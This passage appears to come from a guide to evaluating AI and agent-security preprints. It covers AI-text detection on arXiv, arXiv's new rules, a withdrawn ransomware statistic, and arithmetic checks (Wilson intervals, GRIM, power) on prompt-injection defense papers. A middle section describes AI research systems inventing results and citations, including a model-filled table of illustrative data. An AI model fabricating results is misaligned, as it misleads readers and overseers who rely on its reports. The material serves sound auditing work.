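The detectors' published error rates are below 2.4% and below 1%. Elazar and Antoniak retested them on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when almost nobody used language models to write papers. Pangram flagged none of the papers, while Alpha flagged 1.9% of ordinary papers and 13.1% of review papers as machine-written. They corrected for these false positives with the same relation between true and observed rates that applies to a judge of attacks, assuming that the false-positive rates hadn't changed since.

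| Computer science papers, 2025 | Alpha, corrected | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Review, survey and position papers | 28.2% | 43.3% |
| All other papers | 18.9% | 23.3% |

The Pangram column includes texts that the detector labeled only "Possibly AI". It is also based mostly on abstracts, which busy authors may be especially likely to leave to AI. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 57.9% of them. By this stricter test, about 16% of ordinary papers and 26% of reviews from 2025 were machine-written.

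In arXiv's Cryptography and Security category, an estimated 13.8% of papers were machine-written, the second-highest share of the ten computer science categories studied. The category's review papers had the highest rate of all, at 31% by Alpha's estimate and 25% by Pangram's. The authors call this result unintuitive and do not explain it.

Neither detector can tell a paper that a model wrote from one that a non-native speaker wrote with a model's help. They also can't detect an AI-run experiment if a person wrote it up.

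Detectors also go out of date. *MELD* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 47% of papers in arXiv's AI category in January 2026 and 30% in June. Authors may have begun writing more of their papers themselves, but it seems at least as likely that the detector misses more of the text written by newer models.

### What arXiv has done about it

arXiv permits authors to use AI if they disclose significant use and take responsibility for the result. Its new rules mainly address volume and carelessness.

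On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors submit them. Elazar and Antoniak object that the announcement contained no data and that the rule targets the smaller part of the problem. Reviews are machine-written more often than other papers, but there are so few reviews that the other machine-written papers outnumber them by almost six to one.

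They also consider the rule unfair to some fields. It could exclude nearly half of the papers in Computers and Society, but only 2% to 3% of those in Computer Vision. Their classifier counts 60% of the papers that the OpenAlex catalog labels "safety research" as reviews. This is a serious drawback for fields that rely heavily on synthesis and argument, although an author can still post a review after a journal or conference has accepted it.

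In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author (Gault, 2026). Before that, an academic email address was enough.

In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include invented references and a leftover instruction to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers. After the year, banned authors must get new work through peer review before they can post it.

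arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Only some authors have to submit peer-reviewed work after a suspension, and the requirement typically ends after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with its own software and through complaints from readers. It usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it leaves the main sanction to the collaboration.

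Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. He told Times Higher Education that thousands of papers a year might qualify, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv acts on only a few of these papers, careless authors have little reason to change. Anna Abalkina, another integrity researcher, welcomes the ban as a measure against paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of papers. She also notes that authors can appeal.

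The ban also raises a fairness problem. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it will fall mostly on newcomers and small teams. These groups do cite more nonexistent works, but an established researcher in a large collaboration who makes the same mistake will probably lose less.

arXiv's limit of two new papers a month, which began on 1 October 2026, also allows no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap and reports that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit applies to whoever submits a paper, so the physics blogger behind telescoper (2026) expects large groups to take turns. October's total was still a record, according to Times Higher Education.

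Avasthi (2026) argues that the limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteers have, just when researchers with AI tools can get from one result to the next in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a moderation mistake hurts the author more. The argument is strongest for a small team with many sound results, but Avasthi doesn't explain who would check them all. According to the disclosure that opens the post, Claude organized the first draft from Avasthi's complaints, and Avasthi then argued with it and revised the text.

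None of these rules tests whether a result is true. An author can invent an attack success rate and still comply with all of them by deleting the chatbot's remarks and checking the references.

### Where "80% of ransomware attacks" came from

A statistic can be unsupported even when every reference exists and the arithmetic is right. In April 2025, MIT's Sloan School of Management issued *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2,811 incidents and wrote in their summary that AI "drives 80%" of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at MIT and the other two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

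The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 incidents. The paper lists eight criminal groups that it calls AI-enabled and gives the number of attacks by each.

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

The numerator therefore includes every attack by these eight groups. If a group once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all of its attacks would be counted, including any that didn't involve AI. At most, the figure could show how many attacks came from groups that use AI for something.

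Even that depends on whether the label was right, and the paper's footnotes give little support for it. For four groups that together account for three quarters of the attacks, they cite general overviews by the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the footnote cites a web page whose title is a prediction that the group will launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, although the analysis covers 2023 and 2024. Only the source for Funksec, which accounts for 74 attacks (2.6% of the total), has a title that describes the group as already powered by AI.

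The paper states its claim more strongly in the summary and subtitle than in the analysis. The analysis attributes 80.83% of incidents to "threat actors utilizing AI", the summary describes AI as driving the attacks, and the subtitle calls them "AI-Driven". In September 2025, a trade publication ran *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), which stated that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic was based on comprehensive real-world data. Anyone who cited that article would have been citing a real source, but the claim was still false.

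Security researchers who respond to such incidents objected. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense and that Marcus Hutchins mocked the methods. Beaumont, quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, mainly argued that incident response companies consistently name older causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Techzine reports that MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

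The withdrawal doesn't establish the true share. Beaumont also made a broad claim when he wrote that ransomware based on generative AI "is not a thing". His evidence about how attackers get in is good reason to reject the 80% figure, but it can't rule out that some attackers used AI to write code or messages.

A less dramatic example from agent security is the 57.69% AgentDojo baseline, which is probably a misprint that a later paper copied. In both cases, the problem was visible only in the table behind the number, not in the sentence that reported it.

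### When an AI system reports results it didn't obtain

The table of illustrative data is the most worrying item on Dietterich's list. A model had filled in the numbers before any experiment had been run, and only a note distinguished the table from a real one. If the author had deleted the note and kept the numbers, the paper would have presented invented data as real.

Research on invented references doesn't measure how often automated research systems do this, but it may help explain why they do. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for citations in 40 areas of computer science, and between 14% and 95% of the citations were invented, depending on the model. Tay, a librarian, tested 100 references from search-based research tools and found that they almost never invent one, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. But these tools still cite real papers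 for claims those papers don't support.

The same safeguard could work for results. If code copies each number from the log into the table, the model can't make one up, though it can still describe the number wrongly or run a bad experiment. If the model types the table itself, a reader has to compare it with the log.

Other AI-run research has shown related failures, such as an agent that proposed turning all of a program's code into comments. In the ROGUE-AI study, about 30% of the incident records that agents compiled needed corrections, though careless copying could explain most of the errors.

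A direct test would give a research system tasks in which some runs crash or some data are missing, then count the reported numbers that no run produced:

fabrication rate = reported results with no supporting run / all reported results

Running the same tasks with nothing broken would provide a control, showing how many mismatches are copying errors. The rate would apply only to the system and tasks tested, since a system that stops and reports a crash on one task may hide a crash on another.

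Acceptance by reviewers can't replace such a test, because reviewers usually score the paper and not its logs. Elazar and Antoniak cite preliminary evidence that fully machine-generated papers can score high enough to be accepted at a workshop.

### Does machine-written mean unreliable?

Dietterich wrote of papers with unchecked language-model output that "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is a sensible rule for moderators, because they have about a minute per paper and authors who leave such output in have lost the benefit of the doubt, but it is too strong as a conclusion about the data. An invented reference shows that nobody checked that part of the text. A careful co-author who never saw the bibliography may have run the experiment months earlier.

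An invented reference is evidence that a paper is careless. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of careless papers and 1% of careful ones contain an invented reference. Finding one multiplies the odds that a paper is careless by ten. Not finding one lowers those odds by only about 9%, because most careless papers don't have one either. A clean bibliography is weak reassurance, and it will become weaker as authors adopt automatic reference checkers.

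Manuscripts that arXiv rejected had a high rate of invented references, which also suggests that such references are linked to poor work. This comparison is partly circular, however, because the moderators and their screening software may have reacted to the references themselves or to the same careless writing.

Machine-like style is much weaker evidence of bad research. *MELD* compares acceptance rates at ICLR, a leading AI conference, with how machine-like each abstract looks. The rates hardly vary across the 90% of papers with the least machine-like abstracts. Among the remaining 10%, reviewers accepted 34.8% in 2024 and 39.2% in 2025, compared with about 40% and 43% of papers in the middle of the range. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of reliability, but if machine-written text usually came with bad research, the gap should be larger than four or five points.

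A paper that discloses its use of AI deserves credit for doing so. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of articles in a medical journal by March 2025, while few authors had disclosed using AI, although the journal required disclosure. Authors who disclose may well be more careful than those who don't, and holding disclosure against them gives other authors a reason not to disclose.

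How much authorship matters also depends on the kind of claim. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 17.6% of sampled proofs on arXiv by August 2026, with a threshold set to flag only one human-written text in 10,000. A reader who doubts one of these proofs can translate it into a formal language and have a computer check every step. If the proof passes and the formal statement matches the paper's claim, it no longer matters who or what wrote the proof.

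Readers can't check an attack success rate this way, because it describes what happened when particular software ran on particular days. Neither the quality of the writing nor whether a machine produced it shows whether those runs took place. The traces can show that, if the authors saved them and they came from the runs in question.

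## Checks a reader can run on reported numbers

Even without traces or code, a reader can check whether a paper's numbers are possible, whether they agree with one another, and how strong a conclusion they can support. The checks below need a calculator and the numbers of successes, cases and runs, which a good paper states.

### What zero successes leave open

If an attack succeeds in k of n cases, the true success rate could be higher or lower than k/n. The textbook margin of error is ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p = k/n. This formula fails when p is zero, which is where defense papers need it. It then gives a margin of zero, even though 43 failed attempts, for example, can't prove that an attack never works.

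The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and the limits are:

[k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

With no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/(n + 3.84).

| Cases, none successful | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 15 | 20.4% |
| 30 | 11.4% |
| 43 | 8.2% |
| 629 | 0.6% |
| 949 | 0.4% |

The first two rows apply to Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents. An agent that causes no harm in 15 runs could still cause harm in a fifth of runs. The third row applies to Shaw's 43 attack scenarios. One success in 43 gives an interval from 0.4% to 12.1%, which overlaps almost completely with the interval for no successes. When there are no successes, a common shortcut, 3/n, gives a slightly lower upper limit because it is one-sided. For 949 cases, it gives 0.3%.

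A "±" in a table isn't always a confidence interval; it can be the standard deviation across runs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report an ASR of 0.00 ± 0.00 for their Sanitizer, and one of their appendix entries is 0.06 ± 0.10. Three runs of 560 cases with zero, zero and one success would produce that entry, since their mean is 0.06% and their standard deviation is 0.10 percentage points. The ±0.00 therefore shows only that the runs agreed, not that the true rate is certain to be zero.

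The same column also contains rates copied from Debenedetti and colleagues, where ± marks a 95% confidence interval. Two entries with the same ± can therefore differ a lot in precision.

### How many cases a comparison needs

To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, a study needs enough cases to have a good chance of detecting a real difference. The usual target is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. If p̄ is the average of the two rates, the number of cases needed per condition is:

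n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 60% against 35%, this gives 61.4, which rounds up to the 62 scenarios that Shaw calculates. The number of scenarios needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks.

| Rates compared | Cases needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 60% and 35% | 62 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 5.5% and 4.7% | about 11,900 |

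The last row is the comparison between Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, which Peng and colleagues made on 949 cases.

If one condition has no successes and both have the same number of cases, the other needs about six successes for the difference to be significant. In a test with 43 attacks per condition, even a defense that blocks every attack can't show a significant benefit unless at least six attacks (14%) succeed without it. A result that falls short doesn't show that the defense is useless. Shaw treats such results as underpowered, meaning that the test was too small to tell whether the defense works.

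The formula assumes each condition has its own cases. Most papers run every method on the same cases, which allows a paired analysis. This can detect smaller differences because it counts only the cases where the methods disagree. Suppose one method stops seven more attacks than another. If those seven are the only cases where the methods disagree, the difference is significant (p = 0.016). If one method does better on 30 cases and the other on 23, the difference is still seven, but p is about 0.4. Both situations can produce the same two percentages, so authors should publish the result for each case.

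### Test cases that share a task

All these formulas treat test cases as independent, but benchmark cases usually aren't. In AgentDojo, many cases share a user task. If the agent never opens the poisoned email in one user task, every injection paired with that task fails for the same reason.

Survey researchers handle this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ measures how alike the cases in a group are. ρ is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than cases from different groups, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. The effective sample size is the total number of cases divided by the design effect.

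One of AgentDojo's results seems to be an example of ρ = 1. Debenedetti and colleagues report GPT-4o's benign utility as 69.00% ± 3.61. The benchmark had 97 user tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 97 rounds to 69.00%, while 434 out of 629 does. The calculation apparently counted each user task once for every injection task in its suite, for a total of 629. Without an attack, those copies are the same run, so the sample is really 97 tasks and the margin should be about ±9 points.

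For attacks on the current version, the 949 cases come from 97 user tasks, an average of 9.8 per task. Assuming ρ is 0.3, the design effect is about 3.6, which leaves only about 260 effective cases. The margin for a rate near 50% then grows from 3 to 6 percentage points, and the upper limit after zero successes rises from 0.4% to about 1.5%.

The result depends heavily on ρ. A value of 0.1 would leave about 500 effective cases, and 0.5 would leave about 180. The cases also share only 35 injection tasks. Grouping by injection task, with the same ρ of 0.3, leaves just over 100 effective cases.

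A reader who has the result for each case can estimate ρ, or skip the formula and recalculate the rate on many random resamples of whole user tasks and whole injection tasks. Comparing two defenses on the same cases reduces this problem, because a task that is easy to attack under one defense is often easy to attack under the other.

### Percentages that can't occur

If an attack runs on 40 cases, its success rate can be 5% or 7.5%, but not 6%. Nick Brown and James Heathers used this idea to develop the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) for averages in psychology papers. A success rate over n cases passes the test if k/n rounds to the printed percentage for some whole number k.

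Bhagwatkar and colleagues' main AgentDojo table is a good place to try this check. They describe the benchmark as having 949 cases and mark the results for several rival defenses as copied from other papers. MELON-Aug is MELON combined with a reminder of the user's request.

| Entry | Printed | Nearest share of 629 | Nearest share of 949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, utility under attack | 32.91% | 207, or 32.91% | 312, or 32.88% |
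| MELON, ASR | 0.95% | 6, or 0.95% | 9, or 0.95% |
| MELON-Aug, utility under attack | 52.46% | 330, or 52.46% | 498, or 52.48% |
| MELON-Aug, ASR | 1.27% | 8, or 1.27% | 12, or 1.26% |
| PromptArmor, utility under attack | 68.68% | 432, or 68.68% | 652, or 68.70% |

All five fit 629 cases, the size of the original benchmark, and four of them don't fit 949.

A percentage can fit a total by chance. Of the roughly 10,000 possible percentages with two decimals, 630 are rounded values of a whole-number count out of 629, so a random percentage fits 629 about 6% of the time. For 949 the chance is about 9.5%. The three MELON entries that rule out 949 would all fit 629 by chance only about once in 4,000 tries. The 0.95% figure fits both totals, so it can't distinguish them.

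The next step is to check the original papers. *MELON* states that it used 629 attack cases, and its GPT-4o results contain the same percentages. *PromptArmor* also states 629, but its utility figure of 68.68% is an average over four attacks, so it is a share of 4 × 629 = 2,516 runs. About a quarter of all two-decimal percentages match a whole number of runs out of 2,516, and 68.68% would also fit 4 × 949 runs, so only the paper's own statement establishes that it used 629 cases.

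More seriously, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' table is labeled as using GPT-4o, but reading *PromptArmor* shows that its agent ran on GPT-4.1 and that GPT-4o only screened the tool results for injections. The table lists PromptArmor's utility of 68.68% a few rows above the Sanitizer's 69.15%. The two figures come from different agents, sets of cases and attacks, so their closeness isn't evidence that the defenses have similar utility.

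The new results seem to come from the larger benchmark. In the appendix, some success rates for the Workspace suite are 0.18%, 0.54% and 0.71%, with no variation between runs. These are 1, 3 and 4 successes out of 560, the suite's current size. No whole number of successes out of the original 240 cases gives any of these rates.

### When a misfit is innocent

A percentage that fails the GRIM test isn't a correctly rounded share of the assumed number of cases. The reason is often harmless. Bhagwatkar and colleagues average over suites and runs, so their own overall rates don't have to be shares of 949. Authors may also have excluded crashed runs or cut off extra digits instead of rounding.

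*MELON* reports a benign utility of 74.88% for an undefended Llama model. No whole number of tasks out of 97 gives that percentage, but 471 out of 629 does, so this entry probably counts each task once per injection, like the AgentDojo result above. The neighboring entries in the table are shares of 97.

Two entries in *PromptArmor* are harder to explain. The paper counts an attack as successful if any of four wordings works, so the lowest possible nonzero ASR is 1 out of 629, or 0.16%, but it reports 0.08% for one version of the defense. That would fit 2 successes in 2,516 runs, so the entry may be an average over the four wordings. The other entry is 0.47%, for the version with GPT-4o, but 3 out of 629 rounds to 0.48%. Either way, the defense stopped nearly all of these static attacks.

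In the paper's adaptive test, the attack success rates above zero are 70.48%, 36.99% and 0.34%. No whole number of cases out of 629 gives any of these percentages, so the test probably used a different set of cases. The description doesn't give the size of that set, so a reader can't calculate how high the true rate behind the 0.34% might be.

The GRIM test is strongest when the number of cases comes from the paper. If a reader instead searches hundreds of candidate numbers for one that fits the reported figure, some will fit by chance, so finding a match proves little.

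The test also can't catch errors in large samples. Any whole-number percentage is possible once there are 100 cases, and any percentage with two decimals is possible once there are 10,000.

### What a margin of error reveals

A margin of error depends on the rate and the number of cases, so a reader can work backward from it:

n ≈ 3.84 × p(1 − p) / margin²

CaMeL's utility under attack in the same table is 54.50% ± 3.9. The percentage seems to have had only one decimal originally, and 54.5% fits both 629 and 949 cases. The margin implies about 626 cases, while 949 would give ±3.2. The margin for CaMeL's benign utility, 53.60% ± 9.9, implies about 97 tasks. CaMeL's row therefore also seems to come from the original benchmark, and its margins, unlike AgentDojo's own, count each user task once.

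The same calculation helps with the conflicting success rates for AgentDojo's standard attack, which are 47.69% in one table and 57.7% in another. The percentages in the second table, which compares several wordings of the attack, correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 629. But nearly all its margins of error imply about 2,500 cases, four times as many. The software probably counted each case four times, which would make the margins half as wide as they should be. Four separate runs are a less likely explanation, because their averages would rarely all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 629.

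The table prints 57.7% ± 2.0. With 2,516 cases, a rate of 57.7% has a margin of 1.93 points, which rounds to 1.9, while a rate of 47.7% has a margin of 1.95, which rounds to 2.0. The printed margin therefore matches 47.7%. A difference of 0.02 points would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the other signs that 57.7% is a misprint.

### Tables that disagree

Many papers report the same quantity in the abstract, the text, a main table and an appendix. A reader can compare these values in a few minutes without using statistics.

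Bhagwatkar and colleagues report GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR) on Agent Security Bench, with no defense, as 68.75% in one table and 73.58% in another. The first table also gives 68.75% for utility under attack, and both figures have the same ±1.00. A reader can first check the PDF, because text versions of papers can scramble columns. Other innocent explanations to rule out are that the tables cover different attacks or different runs, and that the two matching rates are a coincidence.

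The appendix explains the discrepancy. It lists both attack success rate and utility for the combined attack, which the main table is supposed to show.

| Defense | "ASR" in the main table | Utility in the appendix | ASR in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 68.75% | 67.50% |
| Instructional prevention | 59.33% | 59.33% | 66.33% |
| Repeated prompt | 69.12% | 69.12% | 66.88% |
| Spotlighting | 71.17% | 71.17% | 73.58% |
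| Sanitizer | 16.33% | 63.42% | 16.33% |

The utility and ASR columns match, including the ± values, in every row except the Sanitizer's, so somebody seems to have copied the utility figures into the ASR column. The 73.58% in the other table is the ASR with Spotlighting, not with no defense. Letting the agent choose its own tools therefore probably cut the ASR from 67.50%, not 73.58%, to 9.25%.

The Sanitizer still has a large advantage after the correction. Instructional prevention, which adds a warning to the prompt, appeared to cut the attack success rate by nine points, but the appendix shows a drop of only one point.

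The corrected ASR and utility still add up to 136%, so these runs can't have followed the benchmark's rule that sets utility to zero after any call to an attacker's tool.

The Sanitizer's benign utility on AgentDojo is 74.09% in the main table and 67.68% in the appendix. The two places use different attacks, which could explain differences in the other columns but not this one, because benign utility is measured without an attack. The undefended agent scores 83.02% in both places, so the Sanitizer lowers benign utility by either about 9 points or about 15. A reader would need the run records to tell which figure is right.

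A table can also contradict the text. *MELON* describes the "important messages" attack as the most successful of four and the direct attack as the least. That is true for GPT-4o, where the table gives success rates of 51.03% and 3.50%, but the order is reversed for Llama 3.3, at 6.20% and 63.43%. The Llama columns may be in the wrong order, or the models may really differ. The paper treats the difference as real when it discusses why two detectors do worse against direct attacks on Llama, so an error in the table would also affect that interpretation.

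Some apparent errors come from rounding, which a reader can confirm by recovering the counts. Shaw reports that a correction lowered a false-rejection rate from 10.3% to 6.7%, a change of 3.5 points. Subtracting the printed rates gives 3.6, but the counts are 29 and 19 out of 282, and the difference of 10 out of 282 rounds to 3.5%.

### P-values without counts

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good. Calculating it requires counts. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, the authors reconstructed the counts from rounded percentages. They compared a test statistic with standard cutoffs to find a range for the headline p-value, but never calculated the value itself.

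Reconstructing counts from rounded percentages is often harmless in small samples. With 43 cases, each success is worth 2.3 points, so a whole percentage identifies the count. With 949 cases, a reported 5% could mean anything from 43 to 52 successes, and 7% anything from 62 to 71. If a paper reports only "5% against 7%", the difference could therefore be noise (52 against 62 gives a p-value of about 0.33) or strong evidence (43 against 71 gives about 0.007).

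### Many comparisons and the best run

At a 5% significance threshold, a test comparing two methods that don't differ gives a false positive about one time in twenty. A paper that tests five defenses on four models makes twenty comparisons. If none of the defenses works and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

Shaw uses the Holm method, one of several ways to correct for running multiple tests. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the first becomes 0.03 and passes, the second becomes 0.06 and fails, and the third fails automatically.

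Wang and colleagues, who built 108 replications of 96 incidents, use the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, rather than the chance of getting even one. All three p-values in the example would pass. Either method is defensible if the authors count every comparison they made, including the ones they left out of the paper.

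Choosing the best run has a similar effect and is harder to see. On AgentDojo's Slack suite, the ASR for undefended GPT-4o averaged 60.63% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.70 points. Suppose a paper reports only the lowest ASR from ten runs of a defense that does nothing. If results follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so the paper would report about 53%, an apparent improvement of seven points.

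Readers should check how many runs a paper reports and whether the baseline had the same number. The GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is possible for a given sample size, can help. If each run has n test cases, the average rate over three runs is a whole number divided by 3n, and only about a third of such averages also equal a whole number divided by n. If a paper claims three runs but a dozen of its rates all equal whole numbers divided by n, either the runs gave identical results or the rates come from single runs.

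This test can detect a missing run, as in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results on Agent Security Bench, which has 400 cases. Most of their GPT-4o percentages match a whole number of cases out of 1,200, or three runs. The figures for the repeated prompt during attacks, such as 66.88% and 69.12%, match a whole number out of 800, or two runs, but not out of 1,200. One run may have crashed, or the authors may have stopped early to save money. Nothing suggests that they dropped an unwelcome result, but the paper should mention the missing run.

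### Where the arithmetic stops helping

An author who invents results can pass all of these checks by making up the counts and using software to calculate the percentages, intervals and p-values from them. The checks can reveal copying errors and careless fabrication, but consistent tables are only weak evidence that the experiments took place.

The checks also can't show whether the counts measure the right thing. Shaw got an inflated rate of 21.7% by checking only tool names. That rate is 56 of 258 runs, so it passes the GRIM test, and its Wilson interval runs from 17% to 27%. The corrected rate of 1.2% is far below that interval, and running ten times as many cases with the same faulty rule would only have narrowed the interval.

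## How much weight to give a preprint

After checking a paper's judge, harness, attacker and arithmetic, a reader still has to decide how much to believe it. Most papers fail at least one check but still have some value. The reader can express partial belief in a paper as a probability, and use a simple rule to work out how much each new piece of evidence should change it.

### Updating in odds form

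The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = Pr(evidence | claim true) / Pr(evidence | claim false)

A reader can assign a probability to the claim that a defense is robust only if the claim has a definite meaning. It could mean, for example, that a skilled attacker who knows the defense and gets 100 attempts per case will succeed in fewer than 10% of cases. Suppose the reader gives this a 20% chance, and then an independent team attacks the defense adaptively and fails to break it. If that result is five times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.25, or a probability of about 56%.

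The likelihood ratio of five is illustrative, but readers can examine the assumption behind it. If robust defenses pass the test 95% of the time, fragile ones must pass only 19% of the time. Static attacks separate the two far less well. If 80% of fragile defenses also pass a static test, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and the same reader moves from 20% to 23%. A confirmed break above the stated limit lowers the odds much more than a pass raises them, because it is very unlikely if the claim is true.

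Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose five papers report that a defense held, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, and all five used the same harness. Multiplying the ratios gives 3,125, which makes it nearly certain that the defense works. But if the harness never delivers its injections, all five papers would report the same result even if the defense didn't work.

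Let b be the probability that the harness is broken in this way. To keep the formula short, assume that a robust defense always passes and that a working harness lets a fragile one pass 20% of the time. For m papers:

likelihood ratio = 1 / [b + (1 − b) × 0.2^m]

However many papers there are, this can't exceed 1/b. The table starts from 20% and sets b at 20%.

| Papers using the harness | Probability if treated as independent | Probability allowing for a broken harness |
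|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 41% |
| 2 | 86% | 52% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% |

Confirming that the harness delivers its injections would raise the first paper's 41% to 56%, as much as four more papers using the same harness would. Papers also provide less independent evidence when they share a judge, a set of attack texts or a copied baseline. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, a forum post by an interpretability researcher, suggests a good test of independence, which is to ask how well someone could predict the second experiment's result from the first.

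### Where the starting probability comes from

The same post describes "a strong prior" that any paper's bold claim is false. That prior suits some agent security claims better than others.

The best evidence on robustness claims is that Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defenses they retested. If those twelve were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of robust defenses would be 24%. They were not, and the true share could be higher or lower than the sample suggests. It could be higher because the team left out the type of defense most likely to survive, or lower because the twelve were well known and the average new defense may be weaker.

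Claims about defenses that restrict what an agent can do deserve somewhat more initial weight. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* found that attacks on Progent, one such defense, still had a low success rate, and Progent's developers had already tested adaptive attacks on one of its components. But the outside paper used three runs and describes its results as preliminary, so it justifies only a modest increase.

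Reported attack rates have replicated much better. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 jailbreaks, and 24 came within ten percentage points of the published rate. With so few attacks, the true share could be anywhere from 63% to 90%, and the team's one-sided repairs probably increased the number of matches. The team tested the most recent GPT model in each paper's main table, so the result is only weak evidence about secondary figures in an appendix.

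Comparisons between methods start lower than single rates. Nguyen and colleagues reversed rankings just by changing the judge or the setup of the attempts.

| Claim | Starting probability | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| This attack worked at least once | 90%, given a full record of one run | Only an automatic success message as proof |
| This attack succeeds at about this rate | 75% that a rerun under the same settings comes within ten points | An unchecked judge, or a rate for an unnamed model version |
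| This method beats that one | 50% that the order survives a second judge and equal attempts | A small gap, or results copied from different papers |
| This defense is robust | 10% for prompts, filters and training; 20% for enforced limits on actions | Static attacks only, or a broad claim such as "secure" |

These figures are judgments, and the first and third have the least evidence behind them. Readers can change them to see how much they matter. A reader who gives a robustness claim a starting probability of 10% instead of 20% ends at 36% after the same adaptive test. That reader still disagrees with one who started at 20%, but both should want another test before relying on the defense.

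### How well readers can tell

Readers also judge papers by whether the idea sounds likely to work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such judgments are. They described pairs of competing ideas to 25 specialists in language processing and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. About five specialists judged each pair, and the majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%).

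The specialists also barely agreed with one another. On average, 75% of the votes matched the majority, only slightly more than the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins.

The study used only 45 pairs, so the specialists' true accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 63%, and the team describes the pairs as a challenging subset. The answers came from the papers' own results, so a specialist who rightly distrusted a published comparison would have been marked wrong. The specialists also saw summaries of the ideas without any results, so the study tested whether they could predict which idea would win, not whether they could spot a bad experiment. When judging an idea from its description, the study is a good reason to give "this sounds plausible" a likelihood ratio close to 1.

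People have done better at forecasting which social science findings will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola et al., 2021) pooled forecasts for 103 findings. Prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the outcomes, were right 73% of the time, and surveys of the same researchers were right 66% of the time. If the markets had the same error rate for findings that replicated and findings that didn't, their predictions would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. But the forecasters were too trusting. Market prices implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, and 49% did.

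The p-values in the original papers were about as informative as the betting. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* quotes figures from Gordon and colleagues' paper showing that 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Relative to the overall replication rate, these correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.9 and 0.4. This pattern only partly applies to agent security, because a faulty scoring rule applied to a thousand cases can produce a tiny p-value.

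A newer and larger program gives similar results. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 social science papers replicated, and that two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time. Those accuracies come from each group's best-performing metric. The abstract of *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* gives medians of 73% and 68%, checked against only 37 replications. Reporting the best of several scores makes forecasters look more accurate than they are, just as reporting the best of several attempts makes an attack look more effective than it is.

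The closest parallel to agent security research is other research done in a hurry. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared forecasts of whether claims would replicate with the results of 29 replications, of which 19 succeeded. Experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. Predicting success every time would have scored 66%. Both groups' estimates correlated at most weakly with the outcomes.

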